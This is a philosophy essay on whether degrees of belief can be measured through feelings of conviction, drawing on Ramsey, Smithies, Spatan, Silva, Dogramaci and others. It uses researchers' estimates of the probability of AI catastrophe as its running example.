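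Other critics thought that just noticeable differences weren't units at all. *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* quotes one of them, Guild, who refused to call such methods measurement and compared the wider use of the word to having a useful coin stolen from one's pocket. Dzhafarov and Colonius report in *Fechnerian Idea* that, ever since Fechner's book came out, critics have accused him of bad mathematics and of confusion about just noticeable differences.

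The psychologist S. S. Stevens, one of Fechner's later critics, asked people to put numbers on their sensations directly, a method called magnitude estimation. An experimenter might play a tone, call its loudness 10 and ask the listener to give other tones numbers in proportion. One could try the same with conviction, by telling a researcher that their feeling that a fair coin will land heads counts as 50 and asking what number they would give their feeling that AI will cause a catastrophe. They could answer without counting just noticeable differences.

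Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argues that a procedure for producing numbers isn't enough for measurement. Psychologists must also show that the attribute is quantitative, and Michell thinks they used Stevens's definition of measurement as an excuse not to. Measuring conviction has a further problem that measuring loudness doesn't, because the researcher already knows what percentages are and may repeat the p(doom) they had in mind, whether or not they have a feeling to match it.

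Numbers can also be obtained from comparisons alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes mathematical theories of measurement as mapping qualitative relations in the world onto relations among numbers. An order alone doesn't fix the numbers very closely, but *Theory of measurement* explains that extra structure can fix them further, as in conjoint measurement, where the things being compared have several independent components.

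Suppose that how sure someone feels of a story depends on how many witnesses tell it and how reliable they are. This person finds two fairly reliable witnesses as convincing as one very reliable witness, and four fairly reliable witnesses as convincing as two very reliable ones. Going from one witness to two then makes up for the same loss of reliability as going from two to four, so the two increases count as equal steps in conviction. The person only has to say when two stories feel equally convincing. An experimenter can also check whether many such trade-offs are consistent with each other, which goes some way towards the proof that Michell asks for. But these comparisons don't determine which amount of conviction is 10%.

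Comparing events can give felt confidence a numerical value. An AI catastrophe might feel to a researcher exactly as likely as a lottery win for someone holding ten of the 100 tickets. If all the tickets feel equally likely to win, it is natural to put the researcher's credence at 10%. Counting tickets provides the process of addition that Ramsey was looking for, and the researcher only needs to feel when two events are equally likely.

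Bruno de Finetti, who developed a theory of subjective probability independently of Ramsey, tried to derive probabilities from judgements that one event is at least as probable as another. Such judgements must stay consistent when events are combined. If A is more probable than B, for example, then "A or C" must be more probable than "B or C" for any C that can't happen together with either. Suppes recounts that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample in which de Finetti's conditions held but no set of probabilities fitted the judgements. Later theorists solved this problem by using stronger conditions.

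Feelings of likelihood may not obey even the weaker conditions. If a detailed story about an AI-designed pandemic feels likelier to someone than an AI catastrophe of any kind, no probabilities can fit those feelings, because the pandemic in the story would itself be an AI catastrophe.

Ramsey's own theory also gets units from comparisons, though it compares preferences. *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott 2017) explains how. Suppose someone is indifferent between two gambles on a fair coin, one that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and one that pays $60 on heads and $25 on tails. Heads and tails are equally probable, so the values of $100 and nothing must add up to the same total as the values of $60 and $25. The step from $60 to $100 is therefore worth as much to this person as the step from nothing to $25. This method doesn't require finding the smallest difference in desire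 that a person can notice, and Ramsey might have wondered whether feelings of conviction would allow something similar.

### The traveller at the crossroads

Ramsey illustrates his method with a traveller who thinks one of two roads is probably the right one, and who sees someone across the fields who could give directions. The surer the traveller is, the less far they will walk to ask. Let p be the traveller's degree of belief that they are on the right road, r the value of reaching the right destination, w the value of reaching the wrong one and f(x) the disadvantage of walking x yards to ask. Asking gains r − w if the traveller is on the wrong road, so the expected gain is (1 − p)(r − w). At the furthest distance they would walk, d, this gain equals the disadvantage of the walk, so f(d) = (1 − p)(r − w) and p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w). A traveller who values the right destination 100 units above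 the wrong one, and would accept a walk with a disadvantage of at most 10 units, believes to degree 90% that they are on the right road.

The formula assumes that people weigh gains by their probabilities. Ramsey says psychologists had universally discarded this theory of action, but he thinks it is close enough to the truth to be useful, like Newtonian mechanics. The formula also assumes that the traveller can change roads after asking. A researcher who thinks nothing could prevent an AI catastrophe has much less reason to pay to find out if one is coming, whether their credence is 10% or 90%, so their unwillingness to pay wouldn't reveal that credence.

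Ramsey's remaining argument is that belief as a basis of action matters more than feelings of conviction. He says these feelings may vary a great deal from person to person, and that their practical interest is "entirely due" to their being possible causes of action. This is a good reason to prefer his measure when the aim is to predict or guide what people do. But it can't rule out that credences are feelings, or that feelings reveal them, because either could be true even if the feelings had little practical importance.

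"Entirely" is also too strong. A nurse's unease about a patient can be useful to a doctor even if the nurse never acts on it. None of Ramsey's objections to measuring belief by feeling bears on whether a researcher's unease about AI is similarly informative. Later in the essay, when he discusses accuracy, he judges habits of belief by how often they lead to the truth.

### What Ramsey conceded

Ramsey's objection to feelings is narrower than his reputation suggests, since he objects only to using them to account for degrees of belief. He accepts that someone could reasonably say that a person who believes a thing has a feeling, open to introspection, that a person who doesn't believe it lacks. This concession is hard to reconcile with his remark that the strongest beliefs, such as those people take for granted, often come with practically no feeling. If he is right about that, a feeling can't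 be what separates those beliefs from non-beliefs. The concession makes more sense for beliefs that someone is consciously considering.

In *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), Ramsey still describes a belief expressed in words as the words together with a feeling of belief or disbelief, and he leaves partial belief to the theory of probability. In a footnote he invites readers to replace "feeling" with any word they prefer, such as "act of assertion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that he didn't mean a private sentiment, though the footnote could also mean that he didn't care which it was. Ramsey adds that what matters about beliefs is their causes and, even more, their effects.

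Ramsey also concedes that how far people would act on a belief may depend on the degree of some feeling, though he doesn't know which. Elliott reads the 1926 essay as an early form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. A credence's role is to combine with desires to produce action, and a feeling could in principle play that role. But the degree of the credence would then depend on how much the feeling influenced what the person did, not on how intense it was. On this view, if two researchers wanted the same things, and one gave up a career because of a faint unease while the other felt vivid dread and changed nothing, the first would have the higher p(doom).

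By 1929 Ramsey was also dissatisfied with his own measure. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a short note on the earlier essay, he says that the essay's defect was to treat partial belief as something for a psychologist to define and measure, and that a developed science would not accept this sort of psychology. He treats the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. He no longer claims that these laws describe a quantity a psychologist could find by experiment, whether in people's feelings or in their dispositions to act.

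## Recent accounts that put feeling back into belief

Ramsey objected to measuring degrees of belief by feeling, but he allowed that a feeling might separate believing something from not believing it. Smithies defends roughly that view in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*. On this view, to believe something is to feel convinced that it is true or to be disposed to feel convinced. The disposition covers beliefs that a person isn't thinking about at the moment.

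Smithies illustrates the feeling with the 2020 American presidential election. At first he doubted that Biden would beat Trump. He grew more confident as the votes came in, and a few days later he felt convinced, several weeks before the result became official. He thinks being convinced felt different from being confident, and that the difference does not reduce to bodily sensations, mental images or inner speech. Jacovides's worry that Hume's revised theory is trivial applies to Smithies's account too, though Smithies could reply that pain is also hard to describe to someone who has never felt it.

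### Karl's idle conviction

The usual alternative is functionalism, on which a state counts as a belief because of what causes it and what it leads a person to think and do. Smithies objects that a belief could fail to have any of its usual effects. His example is Karl, who feels convinced that an impostor has taken the place of his spouse. Karl has plenty of evidence against this and very little for it. The conviction doesn't make him anxious or move him to call the police, and Smithies stipulates that it does none of the other things beliefs normally do either. (People with Capgras delusion have the same conviction, but in them it may keep some of its normal effects.)

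A functionalist seems forced to say that Karl doesn't believe in the impostor. The philosopher David Lewis tried to avoid such conclusions about abnormal people by counting a state as a belief if states of the same physical kind work as beliefs in most of the population. Smithies replies that we can imagine a Martian who is the only one of its kind and whose beliefs are as idle as Karl's. Lewis had to deny that such a creature has beliefs, and he admitted that this was counterintuitive.

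Smithies also argues that if Karl has no belief, nobody can explain what is wrong with him. Karl is irrational in feeling convinced against the evidence, and irrational again in doing nothing about what he feels convinced of. The standards he violates are the ones that apply to beliefs, which should fit what a person perceives, fit the person's other beliefs and guide what the person does. They don't apply to imagination, since there is nothing irrational about imagining an impostor without any evidence. Smithies puts the general argument like this:

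1. All feelings of conviction, and all dispositions to have them, are subject to the rational norms that govern beliefs.
2. All mental states that are subject to those norms are beliefs.
3. Therefore all feelings of conviction, and all dispositions to have them, are beliefs.

The first premise is hard to deny, because people often criticise each other for feeling surer than the evidence warrants. The second is more doubtful, because an opponent could say that the norms apply to judgements as well as beliefs, and that Karl judges that his spouse is an impostor without believing it. Smithies calls this distinction spurious. He thinks a judgement is just a belief that someone has at a particular moment, and that using a different word hides what the two have in common. He may be right, but the dispute is then partly about which states should be called beliefs, and a functionalist who cares mostly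 about predicting behaviour has a reason to reserve the word for something that Karl lacks.

A functionalist who concedes less could also ask what makes Karl's feeling a conviction about his spouse when it isn't connected to anything else he thinks or does. Smithies assumes that the character of the feeling is enough to make it one. He defends this assumption elsewhere, but here he argues only against people who accept it.

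### Juliet's grading

Eric Schwitzgebel, whose theory treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions to act, react and feel, offers a counterexample. Juliet has studied the research on race and intelligence and finds the case for equality convincing. She sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent and can defend the claim in an argument. But she is surprised when a black student does better than the white students, and she gives black students lower grades for equal work. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no definite fact about whether Juliet believes in equality, because she has only some of the dispositions in the cluster.

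Smithies thinks Juliet plainly does believe in it. She asserts it sincerely. She also knows that it is true, and people can't know what they don't believe. And her conviction is the rational response to her evidence, and the rational response to evidence this strong is belief. Schwitzgebel can resist each point by saying that what Juliet asserts and knows is a judgement. Smithies answers that the concept of belief would then serve very little purpose.

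Schwitzgebel also worries that crediting Juliet with the belief lets her off too lightly. Smithies replies that saying someone believes something isn't praise, and that crediting Juliet with the belief lets us say exactly what is wrong with her. Her grading falls short of an opinion she holds for good reasons. He compares her with Julian, who feels convinced of his own racial superiority but never treats anyone differently because of it. On the cluster theory they are both in-between cases, although Juliet has followed the evidence and Julian hasn't. This is a good reason to want a word for what each of them feels convinced of, but knowing what Juliet feels convinced of doesn't help a student predict how she will mark an essay.

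A researcher who feels convinced that AI will kill everyone within ten years, but still pays into a pension and plans a sabbatical twelve years from now, is in Juliet's position. On Smithies's view, the researcher believes this but is failing to act on it, while on Schwitzgebel's view it may be indeterminate whether they believe it.

Hardly anyone who gives a p(doom) of 10% feels convinced that a catastrophe will happen, though, and Smithies's theory barely covers such people. He defends it for all-or-nothing belief, which he distinguishes from graded confidence because it is irrational to believe something when you know that you don't know it, but it can be perfectly rational to be highly confident of it. Researchers who give 3%, 10% and 40% may all feel convinced neither that the catastrophe will happen nor that it won't. On his theory, none of them would then have a belief about whether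 it will happen.

One could extend the theory to say that a credence is a disposition to feel confident to some degree. Smithies does talk about feeling "increasingly confident" and feeling more or less conviction than the evidence justifies. But the extension would face Ramsey's difficulty of saying which intensity of feeling counts as 10%.

### Confidence without credences

The philosopher Sergiu Spatan avoids the difficulty by dropping credences. Philosophers usually explain why people seem to believe things more or less strongly by saying that people have credences and that confidence is the same thing as credence. In *Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences* (2025), Spatan instead defines confidence as a metacognitive feeling, which comes in degrees and arises from a person's monitoring of their own thinking. He holds that this feeling and ordinary beliefs about probabilities together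 explain everything that credences were supposed to explain.

On this view, the 10% in a researcher's p(doom) is part of what the researcher believes, not the strength of a belief or feeling, just as 10,000 is part of the belief that a town has 10,000 inhabitants. The researcher believes that a catastrophe has a probability of 10%, and separately feels more or less confident about that. This fits the case of the fair ten-sided die, where a person can be quite sure that the probability of a seven is 10%. It also avoids Ramsey's demand for units, because nobody has to divide a feeling into tenths.

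But beliefs about probabilities may not fully explain degrees of confidence. Someone who has never thought about probability can still be surer that the sun will rise tomorrow than that they will go to the gym. Only the feeling of confidence could account for that difference, and a feeling alone seems to give beliefs a ranking without numbers.

It also matters what "probability" means in the researcher's belief. If it means how confident the researcher is, the number again describes a degree of confidence, and Ramsey's question arises again. If it means a frequency, there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. The best candidate is probably how strongly the available evidence supports the prediction, but people can have a degree of confidence without any opinion about that. Suppose an urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone about to draw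 a ball may expect black exactly as much as white, yet refuse to say that the probability of black is 50%, because for all they know nearly every ball is white. A defender of Spatan can reply that the evidence is the same for both colours and so supports black to degree 50%, but there is no such symmetry in the case of AI. Some researchers who say "10%" may never have accepted any claim about what the evidence supports, and may be reporting only how confident they are.

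### Feelings of uncertainty as estimates of likelihood

Spatan's proposal depends on confidence being a response to one's own thinking. Peter Carruthers disagrees, at least about feelings of uncertainty, partly because of research on animals. Spatan (2024), in *Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty*, describes an experiment in which rhesus monkeys and people classified patterns of dots as sparse or dense. They got a reward for a correct answer and an unwelcome pause for a wrong one, and they could press a third symbol to skip the pattern. Both species skipped more often as the patterns became harder to classify, and the people said afterwards that they had skipped when they felt uncertain.

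Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that estimates of risk explain this kind of behaviour better than the idea that the monkeys were monitoring their own uncertainty. A monkey that expects to lose by answering has a reason to skip, and it can expect this without representing its own state of mind. In a definition that Spatan quotes, Carruthers therefore treats feeling uncertain as an emotional response to judging that an action will probably fail, or at least that its chance of success is too low for the stakes and the person's tolerance of risk.

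Carruthers mainly discusses uncertainty about actions, but Spatan works out what the idea would imply for uncertainty about whether something is true. In the simplest version, people feel certain of a proposition when they estimate its probability to be above a fixed threshold, and uncertain when they estimate it to be below. This would support using feeling as a gauge of credence, because the probability estimate would produce the feeling.

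Spatan's main counterexample involves two doctors, Sarah and Hannah, who have both had the same disease. They know that the chance of catching it twice is 0.001%, so each thinks it 99.999% likely that she won't. A second infection would hardly matter to Sarah but would kill Hannah. Sarah feels certain that she is safe, but Hannah doesn't and takes every precaution. A fixed threshold can't explain both reactions, because 99.999% would have to be above it for Sarah and below it for Hannah.

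A defender could say that fear has lowered Hannah's estimate, so that she quotes 99.999% but at some level expects to fall ill. Spatan answers that we can imagine a perfectly rational person with an even higher estimate who still feels uncertain because the stakes are so high. People who share this intuition will accept the answer, but it concerns an imagined person, and it would take an experiment to show how often real people's feelings and estimates differ in this way. Hannah's feeling might also be dread, which she could easily describe as not feeling certain.

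His other case is harder to explain by fear. Clotilde reads that the probability of signing your name exactly the same way twice is 0.001%, and feels certain that she never will. Later she buys a ticket in a lottery with 100,000 participants and works out that her chance of winning is also 0.001%, but she doesn't feel certain that she will lose. Spatan suggests that people who buy a ticket picture winning vividly, while nobody pictures two identical signatures.

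A larger lottery makes the case more damaging. In a footnote, Spatan imagines feeling less certain that he will lose a lottery than that he will never repeat a signature, though the probabilities are 99.999999% and 99.999%. In log-odds those are about 18.4 and 11.5, so the weaker feeling accompanies a much higher credence. A rule for converting feelings into probabilities can be uneven, but it must assign higher probabilities to stronger feelings. If felt certainty can fall while credence rises, no single rule will work for all propositions, though one might still work for propositions that people picture in similar ways.

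### A threshold that moves with the stakes

The qualification in Carruthers's definition suggests a better version, in which the threshold rises when more is at stake. Spatan doesn't give a formula, but Ramsey's traveller at the crossroads supplies one. Suppose precautions cost c and would certainly prevent a reinfection that does harm h. If p is the probability of staying well without them, they are worth taking when (1 − p)h is greater than c. They stop being worthwhile once p reaches 1 − c/h, which could serve as the threshold for feeling safe. With invented costs, the doctors come out like this:

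| | Sarah | Hannah |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying well | 99.999% | 99.999% |
| Cost of precautions | 1 | 1 |
| Harm of reinfection | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Threshold for feeling safe | 99% | 99.9999% |

Sarah is above her threshold and Hannah is below hers, as the example requires. But the feeling is now a poor guide to the probability. From Sarah's feeling we could infer only that she puts her safety at 99% or more, and from Hannah's only that she puts hers below 99.9999%. The threshold would be higher still for human extinction, unless nothing could be done to prevent it. A researcher who doesn't feel certain that humanity will survive might have a p(doom) of 0.01% or 50%.

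Spatan rejects the moving threshold for another reason. He thinks that feelings of certainty and uncertainty are assessments of a person's epistemic position, or how well placed they are to know something, and that practical stakes are no part of that position. In one example, an eccentric millionaire offers you $1,000,000 to feel uncertain whether you have two hands, and can check whether you feel uncertain. Spatan argues that if stakes set the threshold, you could collect the money by raising yours. Instead, you would have to look for a real ground for doubt, perhaps by thinking about evil demons or brains in vats. The money gives you a motive for looking, but it isn't a reason to doubt that you have hands. Similarly, a terrorist who threatens to shoot you unless you feel certain that the Earth is flat can't make you certain of it by lowering your threshold.

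These examples are less effective than the two doctors, because the millionaire pays for the feeling itself, whereas Hannah's stakes depend on what happens if she is wrong about being safe. The $1,000,000 doesn't depend on how many hands someone has, so a threshold that responds only to the consequences of error would not move. Carruthers could therefore accept everything Spatan says about bribes and threats. He would still have to accept that feeling certain is partly a practical matter, but that seems tolerable, since his theory began with monkeys deciding whether to risk a pause.

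In Spatan's own account, the feeling of uncertainty signals that a question needs more inquiry, and the feeling of certainty signals that inquiry can stop. His opening example is leaving for a holiday and suddenly wondering whether the stove is off. The uncertainty makes you go back and check, and it goes away once you have. The signal comes from the state of your own thinking, including how easily the relevant information comes to mind, so it can change while your estimate of the probability stays the same.

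That fits the stove case well but Hannah's less well. She has the same evidence as Sarah, so if the feeling signals only whether the evidence is good enough to stop inquiring, at least one of them has received a wrong signal. Spatan accepts that stakes can bias the feeling, but Hannah's reluctance to feel safe doesn't look like a bias, and she needs a mask rather than more reading about the disease. On his account, a researcher's unease about AI would be a sign that the question of survival isn't settled, which is presumably true but compatible with nearly any p(doom).

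### Conviction as readiness to rely on something

Silva (2025), in *On Believing and Being Convinced*, agrees with Smithies that being convinced is a state worth studying in its own right. But he thinks it comes in degrees, depending on how strongly a person is disposed to rely on a proposition. To rely on a proposition is to assert it, act on it or use it as a premise when it seems relevant.

In Silva's example, Sam looks into his wallet and sees only €10. Soon afterwards his mother might ask to borrow €5, a shop might charge him €9, or someone might ask whether he has any money. In each situation Sam either relies on the proposition that he has only €10 or doesn't, and his degree of conviction is the proportion of such possible situations in which he does. A situation counts only if the proposition seems relevant to Sam, the laws of nature and his ways of thinking are unchanged, and his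 evidence still seems to support the proposition at least as well as before. So if he has since spent the money, his later behaviour doesn't count against his having been convinced. Silva takes the idea from theories of fragility, on which one glass is more fragile than another if it breaks in a larger share of the situations in which something strikes it.

If Sam relied on the proposition in 95 of every 100 situations, his degree of conviction would be 0.95. Silva doesn't try to assign such numbers, since there are infinitely many possible situations and no agreed way to weight them. But he does think the proportion of situations rises from thinking something to being convinced of it to being certain of it.

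Felt conviction normally accompanies conviction in this sense, but Silva holds that one can occur without the other, much as a person who hallucinates has a visual experience without seeing anything. He wouldn't count someone as convinced of a proposition to any noteworthy degree unless they were fairly strongly disposed to rely on it. Karl never relies on the claim about the impostor, so for Silva he isn't convinced of it at all, whatever he feels. Silva suggests a truce: Smithies has described the felt side of belief, and Silva has described the side that matters for predicting and coordinating what people do. The truce seems about right for Juliet. We can describe both what she feels convinced of and how often she relies on it, and it matters little which we call "belief".

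Silva also uses lotteries to separate degrees of conviction from credences. Someone who buys a ticket may be extremely confident that it will lose, but they don't throw it away, and if asked they say that it will very probably lose. They rely on the proposition that the ticket will very probably lose, not on the proposition that it will lose. In an extreme case, a person could be 99.999% confident that their ticket will lose and never rely on that proposition, so their degree of conviction in it would be zero.

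On this account, a ticket holder who relies on losing in only a tenth of the relevant situations has a conviction of 0.1 that they will lose. The probabilities of a proposition and its negation must add up to 1, so if convictions were probabilities, the ticket holder's conviction that they will win would have to be 0.9, which Silva points out would be absurd. Since the ticket holder isn't being irrational, Silva concludes that even ideally rational people's degrees of conviction don't have to behave like probabilities.

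The same thing can happen with p(doom). A researcher might rely on humanity's survival in 60% of the relevant situations, such as when choosing a mortgage, and on catastrophe in 2%. In the rest, such as when an interviewer asks about it, they might rely only on the claim that catastrophe has a probability of 10%. Their degree of conviction would be 0.6 for survival and 0.02 for catastrophe, but they would tell the interviewer 10%.

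### Numbers that obey the probability axioms

Degrees of conviction in Silva's sense don't satisfy the axioms of probability. One axiom requires that when two propositions can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. If a lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one must win, a sensible person relies fully on the proposition that some ticket will win, but doesn't rely at all on any particular ticket winning. Their degree of conviction is therefore 1 that some ticket will win and 0 for each ticket, although the axiom requires the degrees for the individual tickets to add up to 1.

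Belief in Smithies's sense also breaks the rules of probability if we score being convinced as 1 and not being convinced as 0. A researcher who feels convinced of neither catastrophe nor survival scores 0 for both, but the two scores should add up to 1. This isn't a problem for Smithies, since he never meant to supply credences.

Spatan's researcher can satisfy the axioms by believing that catastrophe has a probability of 10% and survival a probability of 90%. These add up because the researcher has done the sum correctly. The axioms constrain the content of the researcher's beliefs, and the feeling of confidence plays no part. On Carruthers's account, the numbers that might obey the axioms are the estimates of likelihood that produce the feeling. But a human or animal estimate that guides action and comes in degrees sounds very much like a credence, so his theory explains a feeling in terms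 of credences or something close to them. It does not explain what makes an estimate 10% rather than 12%.

In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue that attempts to define or measure credences by bets, or to analyse them through preferences as Ramsey did, all fail. Their example is a Zen monk who has opinions about Mount Everest but no preferences. They propose to treat degree of belief as a primitive concept, which a theory uses without defining, much as geometers reason about points. In the standard theory, a rational person's credences obey the probability axioms and combine with desires to guide decisions. On their view, people understand what a credence is by understanding this theory, without having to translate it into feelings or behaviour.

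Eriksson and Hájek's proposal gives the right mathematics, but only because it requires rational credences to be probabilities. Nobody has identified a quantity in the mind and then shown that it adds up as probabilities do. Ramsey's note of 1929 had moved towards a similar view. The proposal also does little to explain why 10% rather than 5% is the right report of a researcher's opinion. It is the right report if the researcher's credence is 10%, and according to Eriksson and Hájek, credence has no more basic definition.

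A person who accepts this can still treat feelings as signs of credences. If credences are not defined in terms of bets, a feeling of confidence is in principle no worse a sign of a credence than a bet is. But these signs can conflict. A researcher may say that the probability of catastrophe is 10%, make plans that would suit someone whose credence was 1%, and find on reflection that catastrophe feels about as likely as a coin landing heads. The primitive concept of credence does not determine which of these to trust.

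## How people know their own degrees of belief

A researcher's words, plans and feelings may suggest different credences in AI catastrophe, yet the researcher may still insist on having an opinion and knowing roughly what it is, say near 10%. If the researcher is right, and Ramsey was right that a credence isn't a felt quantity, the researcher must know it in some way other than by feeling it.

In *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, Dogramaci (2016) looks for a way to know them by introspection. He agrees with Ramsey that he doesn't learn how strongly he believes something by measuring a feeling. But he thinks theorists of probability were too quick to conclude that introspection can't reveal credences, because introspection needn't involve inspecting feelings. He uses "introspection" to mean any way of learning about your own mind that other people can't use to learn about it. He says that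 outside a casino, nobody can honestly report an exact credence in most ordinary matters, but people can say that they have a fairly low degree of belief in one thing and are roughly fifty-fifty on another.

The main alternative is that we know our own credences the same way we know other people's. David Lewis thought that everyone implicitly knows a theory of how beliefs and desires produce action, and can use it to work out what somebody believes from how they behave. Dogramaci objects that behaviour doesn't settle what someone's credences are. Mathematicians have proved that if someone's choices are consistent enough, only one set of credences that obeys the probability axioms will explain them. But if the credences don't have to obey the axioms, other combinations of credences and desires explain the same choices equally well. Lewis would have recommended assuming that people are rational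 wherever possible, but showing that someone could be obeying the axioms doesn't show that they are.

### Four theories of introspection

Philosophers have written a great deal about how people know what they believe, but Dogramaci found almost nothing about how they know their degrees of belief. So he asks whether each of four theories of how people know their beliefs could be extended to degrees of belief.

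On the self-scanning theory, the brain has a mechanism for detecting its own states, much as vision detects shapes. Whether this mechanism detects credences depends on how the brain happens to work. People might have what Dogramaci calls "the deluxe version of the self-scanner", which detects credences, or a basic one that detects only which of two beliefs is stronger. The theory allows for the deluxe version but gives no reason to think we have it. If we did, and its results came as feelings, felt confidence would indicate credence after all.

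Constitutivists think that believing something partly consists in being disposed to think that you believe it. Dogramaci suggests that a credence of 10% could likewise partly consist in a disposition to think that your credence is 10%. This would explain why people usually know what they believe, but it makes their mistakes harder to understand. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, describes a racketeer's wife who has never seen him do anything illegal. She sincerely tells a detective that her husband is just a businessman, though deep down she doesn't believe it. Roush follows Ramsey in treating a credence as a disposition to act, and people can be wrong about what they are disposed to do. Smithies might say of the wife, as he did of Juliet, that she does believe what she sincerely asserts, unless she feels less convinced than she sounds.

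Peter Carruthers denies that people have any direct access to their beliefs. He thinks they interpret themselves with the same faculty they use to interpret others, relying only on sensory evidence such as their own behaviour, mental images, feelings and inner speech. He warns that inner speech is imperfect evidence, because people have motives for what they say to themselves, just as they do for what they say aloud. Dogramaci replies that inner speech is still evidence, and that nobody else can hear it. Because Carruthers also counts feelings as evidence, on his theory a researcher could use a sense of unease as one clue to their credence, even if the unease isn't the credence itself.

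The transparency theory comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who remarked that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about the world, not about yourself. You consider governments and armies, and if you conclude that war will come, you can add that you believe it will. This method is very reliable, because anyone who infers "I believe there will be a war" from their belief that there will be a war must be right.

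It isn't obvious how the method could reveal a credence, though. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" is a yes-or-no question, and a researcher whose credence is 10% would presumably answer no, as would one whose credence is 0.01%. Inner speech has the same problem if it contains only plain assertions.

### What "probably" expresses

Dogramaci's solution uses credal expressivism, a theory of language developed by Eric Swanson and Seth Yalcin. Someone who says "Birds fly" expresses a belief about birds without saying that they have it. According to credal expressivism, someone who says "Ed is probably late" similarly expresses a high credence that Ed is late, without reporting their state of mind or needing a theory about objective probabilities. Words such as "maybe", "certainly" and "slim chance" express other credences.

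People can learn about their own degrees of belief from their inner speech. If a researcher notices themselves thinking "there's a slim chance that AI will kill everyone", the thought is some evidence that their credence in this outcome is low.

The transparency theory needs a further step, because it starts from beliefs rather than sentences. Yalcin and Stephen Schiffer hold that believing that something is probably true is the same thing as having a high credence in it. So, without looking for a feeling, Evans can think about governments and armies, conclude that there will probably be a war, and infer that he has a high degree of belief that there will be one.

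Goodman, in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities*, challenges the standard view that how confident someone is of something is the same as how likely they think it is. If Goodman is right, a researcher may learn from their judgement "it's 10% likely" how likely they think the catastrophe is, but not how confident they are of it. That would matter less for p(doom), which is a probability, than for any attempt to identify that probability with felt confidence.

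### From a ranking to numbers that add up

Dogramaci thinks his hardest problem is that introspection may yield only a ranking. Suppose a researcher can tell that they are less confident of an AI catastrophe than of a coin landing heads, and less confident still of a large asteroid strike. That ranking fits credences of 10%, 50% and 1%, but it also fits 40%, 50% and 30%. For credences to be probabilities, they must also add up across possibilities that exclude each other, but a ranking doesn't give those sums. From a ranking alone, we also can't say that two researchers have the same credence, or that a piece of evidence raised someone's credence only slightly.

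People can't work out their exact degrees of belief just by introspecting on their preferences among bets. Dogramaci points out that even someone who knew their preferences perfectly, and how much they valued each outcome, could only rank their degrees of belief, unless they already assumed that those degrees obeyed the probability axioms.

He turns again to ordinary language, which has more exact expressions than "probably". People say that one thing is "twice as likely" as another, or that the odds are five to one. Someone about to roll a die might think that a two, a four and a six are each a third as likely as an even number. If these thoughts express their credences, their credence in an even number is the sum of their credences in those three numbers. If they also think that an even number is half as likely as a number from one to six, which they are certain of, then their credence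 is 1/2 in an even number and 1/6 in a two.

Dogramaci admits that this doesn't cover cases that divide less neatly. For example, two teams, Home and Visitor, are about to play a match that could end in a draw. He leaves open how a fan knows that their credence that one of the teams will win is the sum of their credences in a Home win and in a Visitor win.

An AI catastrophe is more like the match than like the die. The sides of a die are alike, which gives the thrower a reason to say "a third as likely" rather than "a quarter as likely", but a researcher has no equally likely parts to divide the future into. They can still say "one in ten" about an event that could happen only once as easily as about a lottery, because credal expressivism doesn't require past cases to count. They might say that survival is nine times as likely as catastrophe. Since one or the other must happen, their credence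 in catastrophe is then exactly 10%, provided that the two credences add up to 1. But introspection was supposed to show that credences add up, and here the researcher has to assume it.

Suppose the same researcher is asked about particular routes to a catastrophe. They put 4% on a pandemic that someone designs with AI and 7% on AI systems seizing power, and treat these as exclusive. The total is 11%, already more than the 10% they gave for a catastrophe of any kind. Their credences may violate the axioms, or they may have coherent credences and have put slightly wrong numbers on them. Credal expressivism gives no way to tell which, because its only evidence is the numbers. The method does produce a number for a one-off event, but the number is only as exact as whatever led the researcher to choose those words. Someone who would have said "one in eight" just as readily has learned only that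 their credence is somewhere around 10%.

### A coin with two heads or two tails

Tang, in *Transparency and Partial Beliefs*, argues that transparency doesn't work for degrees of belief. In the natural version of the method, a researcher finds out how confident they are of a catastrophe by asking how likely it is. But if "it's 10% likely" means "I'm 10% confident", the researcher has answered a question about their own confidence, not about the world. Tang thinks expressivism has the same defect, since someone who is only expressing their confidence isn't making a judgement about the catastrophe. The method is transparent only if "likely" refers to an objective probability, and Tang argues that it then gives the wrong answers.

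Tang's clearest case is Ida, who knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails but doesn't know which. Her credence that it will land heads is 0.5, and she knows this. But she also knows that the objective chance of heads is either 0 or 1, so asking herself what the chance is doesn't tell her that she is 50% confident. She hasn't repressed anything or reasoned badly, so Tang thinks we can't dismiss her case as abnormal.

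Relative frequencies have the same problem with the coin, and they also have trouble with events that happen only once. Ida is 80% confident that the universe began with the Big Bang, but it makes little sense to ask how often the universe began that way.

Tang's most promising candidate is epistemic probability, which is how strongly a person's total evidence supports a claim. Ida's evidence supports heads and tails equally, so the epistemic probability of heads is 0.5, which matches her credence. But people forget their evidence. Suppose a fairly reliable friend once told you something, which raised your confidence in it from 50% to 80%, and your confidence has since drifted down to 70%. If you've forgotten that the friend told you, asking what your evidence supports won't give you 70%. You might consider how clearly you seem to remember the claim being true, but then you would be looking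 inward again.

People are also unsure what their evidence supports. Callum, a trainee doctor, has test results about a patient's tumour and can't tell what they indicate. A senior doctor looks at the same results and says whether the tumour is very likely or very unlikely to be benign, but a loud noise keeps Callum from hearing which. Callum now thinks the epistemic probability that the tumour is benign is either very high or very low, but his credence stays at 50%, and he knows this.

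| What "likely" means | Case | Probability the person judges | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it happens | Ida and the Big Bang | 0, 1 or no answer | 80% |
| Objective chance | Ida and the coin | 0 or 1 | 50% |
| Support from the evidence | Callum and the tumour | Very high or very low | 50% |

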